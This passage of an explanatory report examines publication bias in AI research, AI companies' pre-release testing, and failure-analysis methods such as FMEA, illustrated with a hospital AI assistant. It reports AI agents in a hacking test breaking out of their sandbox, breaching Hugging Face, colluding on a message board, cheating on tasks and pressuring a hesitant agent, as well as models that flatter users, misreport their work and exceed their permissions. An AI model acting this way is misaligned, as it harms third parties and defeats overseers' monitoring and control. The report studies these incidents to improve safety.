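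Researchers can try several analyses until one gives a positive result, which turns a negative study into a publishable one. Registered Reports make this harder because reviewers approve the method before the results are known. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the format reduces publication bias, false positives of this kind, or both. But researchers choose when to use the format, and some may use it for riskier hypotheses or to repeat findings they doubt. That would lower the share of positive results in Registered Reports even if negative results were not being filtered out elsewhere.

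Still, 52 percentage points is a large gap between two groups that work in the same field with much the same training. The most important difference is that one group could count on publication whatever it found, so it is hard to attribute the 96 per cent mainly to an optimistic temperament.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to AI. Many machine-learning papers introduce a method and show that it outperforms older ones, and researchers can keep improving the method until it does. The improvement may then be real, although readers never learn about the versions that performed worse. AI papers could therefore report positive results as often as psychology papers do, but for partly different reasons. Companies also publish much of their evidence in announcements and system cards, which don't need a journal's approval, so a promise of publication wouldn't change what they choose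 to report there.

### Researchers who think harm matters but don't look for it

None of the 20 computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed proactively considered the unintended consequences of their work. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 had already seen their own work have unintended consequences. One had put a prototype online without expecting much interest, and the public made more than a million attempts to trip it up.

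The researchers blamed time pressure for much of this. One described the urge to skip such questions as "I want to keep going". A full professor said that junior faculty were too busy to think about these issues and that he didn't blame them. Another participant said that grant applicants usually present their research's impact positively because they want the money. Two who discovered harmful effects after publication found that they couldn't add a warning to their papers without retracting them or contributing substantial new work.

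They also wanted guidelines, checklists and examples of past mistakes. Some tools already existed, such as Envisioning Cards, which prompt designers to think about a product's effects on society, but none of the 20 reported using them. Do and colleagues note that these tools take a lot of time and effort and are aimed mostly at product designers. So the participants may have lacked time and suitable tools more than tools in general.

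Several researchers wrongly believed that their university's ethics board would catch the problem. These boards protect the people who take part in a study, and the American rules that govern them bar them from reviewing a study's effects on society.

The interviews also show individual bias. Some participants thought their research was unlikely to do harm because they meant well, or because it was too obscure for anyone to misuse. This resembles ordinary optimism bias, and it is striking because nearly all the participants had already had an unpleasant surprise.

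These interviews can't show which explanation matters most, because people who are asked why they neglect something they call important may prefer to blame the system they work in. However, 13 of the 18 researchers who had seen unintended consequences described how the experience had affected later decisions, and some had abandoned a project or an idea. Their response to evidence of harm counts against plain indifference and gives some support to the view that they lacked a way to get that evidence sooner.

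### What companies change before publication

In December 2020, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* reported that Google had introduced a review of papers on "sensitive topics". These included self-driving vehicles, the oil industry, China and bias in Google's own services. Researchers had to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before working on them. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

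Individual papers are more revealing than the policy. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carries the full Reuters story, describes a paper on systems that recommend videos and other content. A draft raised concerns that these systems could spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and increase political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The published version said such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed all references to Google products.

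Google's reviewers didn't always remove a paper's main finding. Another group showed that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After the authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, the authors removed a discussion of how this might violate copyright or privacy law. Google then published the paper with the finding intact.

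Optimism bias can't account for these changes, because the authors had already written down the bad news. Google declined to comment for the story. In a statement that month about a separate dispute, its senior vice president Jeff Dean said the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review of papers. He also said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. The few cases Reuters documented show what Google's reviewers sometimes did, but not how often they did it.

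That separate dispute concerned Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the possible harms of language models. Google says it accepted her resignation, and Dean said the paper dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. Reuters couldn't determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

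OpenAI faced a similar accusation five years later, when WIRED reported that it had grown reluctant to publish economic research that put AI in a bad light. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said at least one other member of the team had also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist reported to its head of global affairs, a former political adviser known for damage control. It also notes that Cunningham now works at METR.

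OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its chief economist and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he also wrote that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". That could mean solving problems as well as describing them, but managers could also use it to justify holding back a paper until they have a solution to offer.

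In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), Miles Brundage, who had been OpenAI's head of policy research, gave "more freedom to publish" as one reason for leaving. He still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

The case against OpenAI is weaker than the case against Google, since neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a paper that OpenAI altered or withheld. OpenAI has since published some unwelcome numbers. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) presents a framework for judging which occupations AI is likely to affect. According to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, the company's economists put 18 per cent of jobs at high near-term risk. OpenAI published this after the public dispute, so it doesn't show whether the company would have done so without the dispute.

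OpenAI has also announced a programme to pay for independent research on AI's economic effects (Republic World, *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*). How independent the research is will depend on who chooses the projects and whether the researchers can publish without the company's approval.

### When bad news pays

Bad news about AI can also help the people who report it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make this case about research on "scheming", the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals its developers didn't intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and say they take such risks seriously. But they worry that most papers on the subject come from a small, close-knit group that already expected very powerful AI soon, and that the press heavily publicises the claims. A researcher in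 that position has reason to read an ambiguous result as an alarming one.

One well-known example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. According to the card, the model tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The full exchange isn't public, so outsiders can't check what other hints the model received. The story was alarming, but it also made the model sound clever, which may have benefited OpenAI.

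Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a study of models that cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games, which they accept as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might simply have been playing badly. Their criticism covers work up to mid-2025 and concerns how researchers tested the models, so it does not establish how later systems behave.

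They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace was a believer at first, and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He then recorded every session and counted the signs, and the recordings showed that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Terrace had as much to gain from success as his rivals did, but he changed his mind because he used a better method. After he published the result, funders withdrew from the whole field.

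## What do AI companies check before release, and how do failures get through?

In May 2025, shortly after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that had passed its pre-release tests, OpenAI listed those tests in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Readers can work out from the list which faults each test could find and which tests could stop a launch.

### The checks OpenAI ran in 2025

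In offline evaluations, the company scored a model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, without involving users. These evaluations would show that a model had become worse at algebra, but they could only detect faults that somebody had written questions about.

Experienced staff also chatted with each model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". They can notice something odd that nobody thought to measure, but their impressions are hard to weigh against a table of scores.

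OpenAI called only its safety evaluations "blocking." These evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. If a model might be among the most capable, OpenAI checked whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company red-teamed it. The company also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

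OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. OpenAI counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, asked people which of two answers they preferred, and looked at how they used the product. This can show that people like a model, but they can like one that is bad for them.

OpenAI therefore had a rule for stopping a model that helped attackers, while stopping one that misled ordinary users was a matter of judgement.

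### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI now starts its safety reviews well before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. For GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Employees can give a model access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so a misaligned model could do damage before it reaches customers.

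Outsiders are also beginning to examine companies' checks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run. The four firms have not yet reported their findings. OpenAI had promised independent assessments in an accord with the White House, and it announced the agreements soon after California sued it over a series of incidents.

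More reviews help only if somebody has thought of what could go wrong. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI to examine how these companies identify what could go wrong. Safety frameworks are public documents that set out which dangerous abilities a company watches for and how it will respond. The frameworks mentioned workshops, expert exercises, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method of identifying hazards.

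In a workshop, people identify the hazards they happen to think of, while FMEA and STPA make analysts go through a system step by step. Mylius, who was making the case for STPA, argues that without such a method a company can't be confident that it has missed no significant risk. Companies may do more than they describe in public, but outsiders can't judge a method that a company doesn't describe.

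In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any training run for its most advanced models. It described full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, as an aspiration, but by November it said it had introduced them. A safety case organises the evidence about known hazards, but somebody has to find those hazards first, and a company could still do that through the same workshops and discussions that Mylius criticised.

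### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

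For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of four changes adds 1 point to the flattering answer. An engineer who tests each change alone will find the frank answer still ahead by 2 points, but with all four changes in place, the flattering answer wins by 1.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and its offline evaluations generally looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But none of the required launch tests measured it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Some of them still said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

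Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence that it didn't flatter them. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign of success, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and testing.

OpenAI's metrics were good but its testers felt vaguely uneasy, and it decided to launch. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

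OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Only the longer account disclosed that the company had overruled their warning, which is a different kind of mistake from missing a problem and needs a different remedy.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to letting problems such as deception, hallucination and personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was an impression and the A/B results looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release. The company had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it said it would publish known limitations for future updates, even small ones.

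### When the test itself does the damage

To test whether a model could help hackers, a company has to let it try to hack something, so the test itself can cause harm. In July 2026, during such tests, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company did not intend to release. A check before public release would therefore have come too late.

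The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps with little supervision) must exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (22 per cent). Agents rarely gave up on tasks like these, and some took increasingly risky measures to find an answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they left one another messages on an improvised message board. During the incident, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

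OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating. OpenAI says these attempts could not have raised the agents' scores, because its own scoring program did not include the check they were trying to get past.

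OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which each agent worked. But an analysis of the whole test would also have covered what a persistent agent would do when it couldn't solve its task, whose systems it might reach if the isolation failed, and who would notice. OpenAI could have asked the first question without knowing about the software flaws involved, and past results already showed that more than a fifth of the tasks might be impossible for the models.

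The models also lacked many of the protections that customers' versions have, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Testing without those protections is useful because an attacker may find a way round them, but it requires stronger isolation and closer monitoring than the product does. OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These programs covered most of its employees' use of coding agents and many of its most advanced training runs, but not these tests.

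OpenAI staff had seen warning signs. In late May, one team observed an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and repaired what it found, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July, the agents had a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

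Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The independent investigation does little to explain why it didn't. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out May and June. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people did the work over a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had enough access to describe what the agents did that week, but the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings. The Decoder reports that METR has since argued that a thorough investigation would require interviewing staff and being able to rerun the models involved.

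The agents' group behaviour would also have been hard to predict from testing them individually. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the others' activity was "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated because it did not think its instructions covered Hugging Face. It went ahead after a different agent, with no authority to do so, posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

Anthropic found that its Claude models had done something similar to OpenAI's, according to MacRumors (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that both companies have reported security incidents in which test versions of their technology accessed third-party platforms online. These incidents make it less likely that the Hugging Face attack was a freak event, but two companies' experience doesn't show how common the problem is across the industry.

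### What OpenAI did about its test environment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests that gave them tools. It also wrote clearer rules on who could stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff now had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

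On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Detection was much faster than in July, when the agents had been active inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI knew, but stopping the run was still slow. OpenAI has since built a control that, according to IT之家, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though somebody still has to give the order.

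OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. The company fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether there were routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect.

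This was much closer to an analysis of the test environment than anything OpenAI has described doing before July. But outsiders can't yet confirm how well the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

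### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

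The new model was better than its predecessor in one respect. It showed less of what Mint calls "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been very persistent. An improvement on an ordinary usefulness test can therefore make a model more dangerous, and a company that looks only at that score will count the change as pure progress.

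In May 2025, OpenAI said that its tests for deception mostly didn't block launches. Sixteen months later, deception was one of the reasons it blocked one. This is good evidence that the company's practice changed, at least in this case. OpenAI made the decision despite commercial pressure to launch, since the product was nearly ready, its annual developer conference was about to take place, and it was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. But the decision also came eight days after a model had got onto the internet, while the company was under intense public scrutiny, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do with the same results under less scrutiny.

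The delay was short. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI rated the new model's risk "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also the company's first public model to rate "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests.

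Both reports of the launch describe better performance and lower costs. InfoCity gives many of these gains to a decimal place, such as a 5.2 per cent improvement over GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than a third of the cost. Neither report says how often the new model exceeds its permissions or misreports its work, which were the reasons for shelving the previous one. Customers need those rates for both models, more than another benchmark score, to judge whether OpenAI fixed the faults or only reduced them.

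### Why the warnings didn't stop anything

People at OpenAI noticed something wrong before both the GPT-4o launch and the Hugging Face attack. The people deciding on the GPT-4o launch knew about the testers' unease but weighed it against favourable numbers. In the Hugging Face case, the observation from late May never reached the people who needed it in July. A company could fix either problem and still have the other, because giving testers a veto wouldn't get warnings to other teams, and managers who always prefer a score to an impression would do so even if communication improved.

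In both cases OpenAI also had a rule or safeguard that applied to the problem but didn't use it where the problem arose. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Nobody had switched on the monitors that could read the agents' reasoning for the cybersecurity tests. An outsider who saw both on a list of OpenAI's policies and tools might have felt reassured. A more useful list would pair each hazard with the check meant to catch it and the person who has to act on the result.

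The findings about GPT-6.1 Astra were easier to act on. They concerned behaviour that OpenAI was already testing for, OpenAI could compare the results with the previous model's, and the head of safety systems could point to a standard that the model had missed, so nobody had to argue from a feeling. This suggests that companies should turn testers' vague worries into specific tests before launch, although that takes time and some worries will turn out to be unfounded.

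### What hindsight hides

These cases are known mainly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often the checks work. Suppose one company builds 20 models with serious faults and catches 18 of them, while another builds 3 and catches 1. The public sees two faulty models from each company, although the first company's checks caught 90 per cent of its faulty models and the second's caught 33 per cent. Outsiders normally don't hear about faults that a company fixes during development. GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because OpenAI announced that a check had worked.

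Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The testers' unease before the GPT-4o update now looks like an obvious reason to wait, but testers may feel uneasy before many launches that turn out well. If, say, 10 of 100 launches caused serious trouble, and testers were uneasy before all 10 and before 40 of the others, four out of five launches that worried testers would turn out fine. Waiting might still be right even if nobody knew the model was bad, because a week's delay does little harm compared with giving hundreds of millions of people a model that encourages their worst impulses.

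The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company says it used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at spotting that kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it benefits from information that no monitor could have had in July. The rate of false alarms matters too, because a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would catch every incident.

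The alert of 20 September is better evidence, because the monitors were running at the time and nobody knew in advance what the model would do, but it is still only one case. To find out how often their checks work, companies would have to record what each check found before every release, including those that caused no trouble, and compare those records with what happened afterwards.

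## How are a system's possible failures listed and ranked?

Engineers' procedures for listing and ranking a system's possible failures are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a hospital wants to introduce an AI assistant that reads patients' messages and labels each one urgent or routine. The assistant also books appointments and drafts replies using the patients' records. A nurse approves every reply before the hospital sends it. She answers urgent messages as they arrive and routine ones at the end of the day.

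The nurse's check of the replies makes the assistant look safer than it is. Nobody checks the bookings, and the nurse notices a wrong label only when she opens the message, which may be eight hours too late.

### Imagining that the release has failed

People with doubts about a project often keep quiet during planning. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting that brings those doubts out. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns adding a different one until all the reasons are recorded. The manager then looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

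The boss opens a premortem by supposing that the project has failed, so people can explain why without contradicting the boss, as they might in an ordinary review. They also write their explanations alone, which stops the first speaker from setting the direction for everyone else. Klein describes a project to provide military planners with new software for air campaigns. One team member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers had already created a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

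At the hospital, the leader might say that it is six months after launch and the assistant has just been switched off. A receptionist writes that it kept booking patients into a clinic that closes on Fridays. A nurse writes that by mid-afternoon she was approving replies without reading them. An engineer writes that the model missed urgent messages in Polish, and a finance manager writes that the hospital cut a nursing post because the assistant seemed to be doing so well. The choice of participants matters because four engineers would probably have written four versions of the engineer's answer.

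*A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends working backwards from each failure to find what might have led to a different result. Working backwards from the unread replies leads to the number of replies the nurse has to approve in an hour, which the hospital can limit. The guide also suggests considering how the history of similar designs might repeat itself in the new one.

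Klein cites a 1989 study in which people became 30 per cent better at identifying reasons for a future outcome when they imagined that it had already happened. The study tested this kind of imagining, not the premortem, a meeting that Klein devised later. A premortem also has the weakness that Mylius saw in workshops, so a team needs a systematic method such as FMEA as well.

### From functions to scores

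The generic FMEA procedure in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) begins with a list of the system's functions. The hospital assistant's three functions are labelling, drafting and booking. For each function, the team lists the ways it could fail. Labelling can fail in two ways, which need separate rows. The nurse loses a few minutes if a routine message is labelled urgent, but a patient could die if an urgent message is labelled routine.

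Teams can easily divide failures too finely or too coarsely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two incidents as the same failure mode if the same specific measure would prevent or detect both. Suppose the assistant misses one message about chest pain because the patient wrote in Polish, and another because the patient mentioned the pain only in the last line of a long complaint about parking. Translation would help with the first but not the second, so they need separate rows in the table. "Be more careful" is too vague to count as a measure. Analysts should also generally list the original defect rather than the failure to notice it, because otherwise too many different failures would be listed as "the nurse missed it."

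Next, the team writes down the causes and effects of each failure. For example, a wrong label puts a message in the wrong queue, so a person having a heart attack waits until the evening. AI developers often stop before this point. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what a model can do, which is just one input to a risk estimate.

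The team then lists the existing controls and gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence measures how likely the failure is, and detection measures how hard the failure is to catch before it does harm. In the joint handbook of the American and German car-industry bodies, which many manufacturers follow, a detection score of 10 means a very low ability to detect the failure and 1 means a very high one (AIAG and VDA, 2019).

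Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected, but they still multiply the scores and treat a high product as high risk. On that scale, a failure that somebody is sure to catch would look ten times as risky as an otherwise identical one that nobody can detect. Readers of a finished table should therefore check which way its detection scale runs.

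Three rows of the hospital's table might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent message labelled routine | Patient mentions chest pain only at the end of a long message | Treatment comes hours late | Nurse reads routine messages at the end of the day | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
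| Dangerous dose in a reply | Assistant uses an old prescription | Patient takes an overdose | Nurse compares the reply with the record | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Reply too long to be read | Model adds general advice to every answer | Patient gives up and telephones | Nurse can shorten the reply | 3 | 7 | 4 | 84 |

The severity of the long reply depends on what the patient misses in it. Missing an instruction to stop taking a medicine is much worse than an extra telephone call, so the team should give that case its own row.

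### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Engineers multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and traditionally deal with the highest numbers first. The hospital would then start with the wrong labels, which is sensible, but it would deal with long replies before dangerous doses, even though an overdose can kill a patient and a long reply only wastes their time.

The order comes out wrong because the scores are ranks, which show that one thing is worse than another but not by how much. A death may be scored 10 for severity and an annoying reply 3, but nobody has established that the death is three and a third times as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, so two frequent nuisances can rank above a death.

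In a starker example from Quality Digest (2020), one failure scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another scores 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the three scores gives 240 for both failures, although the first can kill the customer and the second can cause only minor annoyance.

Small disagreements can also change the order. If the hospital team rates dangerous doses 3 for occurrence instead of 2, their product rises to 90 and they rank above long replies. The product is also a poor guide to which improvement to make. Making long replies one point easier to detect lowers their product by 21, while the same improvement for dangerous doses lowers theirs by only 20.

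The simplest remedy is to sort by severity first and use the other scores to rank failures of similar severity. The hospital would then put the dangerous dose first, the wrong label second and the long reply last. An older rule, explained in Quality Digest, has a similar effect. It required teams to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores.

In 2019, the two car-industry bodies went further and replaced the product of the three scores in their handbook with tables of "Action Priority" (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its three scores in a table to find a priority of high, medium or low. Severity influences the priority most, followed by occurrence and then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, a team must act on a high priority or improve its controls, and should act on a medium one. SAE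 International's engineering standard *J1739* (2021) also introduced the method.

A lethal failure can still get a low Action Priority if the team scores it as rare and easy to catch. That ranking may be right, but an optimistic team is most likely to get those two scores wrong. Everyone at the hospital can agree that an overdose might kill, but to judge whether the nurse would catch it, they have to predict how their own system will perform. NASA's managers likewise misjudged the likelihood of a disaster, not its severity.

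Sorting by severity is therefore safer when developers score their own work, but it can leave too many failures tied near the top. In a hospital, almost any failure could kill somebody in bad enough circumstances, so a cautious team might give half its listed failures a severity score of 9 or 10. It would then still need the occurrence and detection scores to decide where to begin.

### Actions, owners and new scores

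A ranked list helps prevent failures only if somebody acts on it. In the procedure that VDA QMC (2023) summarises, the team gives each action an owner and a deadline, records what the owner did and confirms that it worked. To guard against the wrong labels, the hospital could add a simple program that sends any message mentioning chest pain or breathlessness straight to the nurse, whatever label the assistant gives it. The head of emergency nursing might own this action, with a deadline two weeks before launch and a test on a thousand old messages.

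Suppose the test justifies lowering occurrence from 3 to 2 and detection from 7 to 4. Severity stays at 9, because a missed heart attack is as dangerous as before. The new product is 72, below the 84 for long replies. Ranked by product, long replies would now be the hospital's most pressing problem, followed by missed heart attacks and then overdoses.

The team should lower a score only when it has made a change and checked the result. In its corrections to the handbook, AIAG (2020) states that the risk and the priority stay the same if nobody takes action. AIAG and VDA also keep the original scores on record, so a reviewer can see which ones the team has lowered and ask why.

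A new control can cause new failures. The hospital's program will also flag a patient's message saying that her chest pain has gone. If it flags too many messages like hers, the nurse will start to skim the urgent ones. The team therefore has to add a row for false alarms.

Language models can help draft the analysis. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, reports that they quickly produce failure modes, causes and effects, and suggest some new ones. But they score failures inconsistently, and people have to check their work. A team could reasonably use a model to add to its list of failures but do the scoring itself. Ideally, the team would write its own list first so that the model's suggestions don't limit what people think of.

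### What machine learning adds

The hospital's table starts with what the assistant does, but some of the causes of failure arise long before anyone switches it on. In 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics, adapted a type of FMEA that manufacturers use on production lines. Their paper, *Introducing The ML FMEA*, treats making a model as a production line with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. Its template already lists failures and remedies for each step, with prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to help a team think of more.

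Several of the listed failures would apply to the hospital. If data collection takes too long, a model may be trained on data from the wrong season, and an assistant trained on summer messages will have had few examples about flu. If the test messages come from the same source as the training messages, good results may be falsely reassuring. If the hospital can't return to an earlier version, it will take longer to deal with a fault that appears after launch.

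Schmitt and colleagues note that machine-learning experts typically know these remedies already, but use them to fix disappointing performance rather than to anticipate dangers. The template is therefore most useful for getting people to apply what they know in time. It should not replace their judgement, because some of its remedies don't match the failures listed beside them. For example, its remedy for poorly designed input features is to document every change to the data, which would help someone trace the mistake but not correct it. The template also keeps the usual product of three scores, along with its flaw. Schmitt and colleagues say a practical demonstration is still to come.

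Their eleven steps say little about an assistant that searches records, uses other software and takes actions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cover these with an "AI-FMEA" that sorts failures into four levels. The hospital could have failures at each one:

| Level | What goes wrong | Example at the hospital | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, its data or its search produces a wrong result | The search finds last year's prescription | Check the date and source of every record |
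| Operational loop | The assistant handles a series of steps badly | The booking software is slow, so the assistant keeps trying and makes four appointments | Limit the number of attempts |
| Agentic conduct | The assistant does something it has no authority to do | It cancels one patient's appointment to make room for another | Let it add appointments but not cancel them |
| Network and governance | Several AI systems, or the arrangements for overseeing them, fail together | A second model checks the doses but makes the same mistakes as the first | Compare doses with limits set by a pharmacist |

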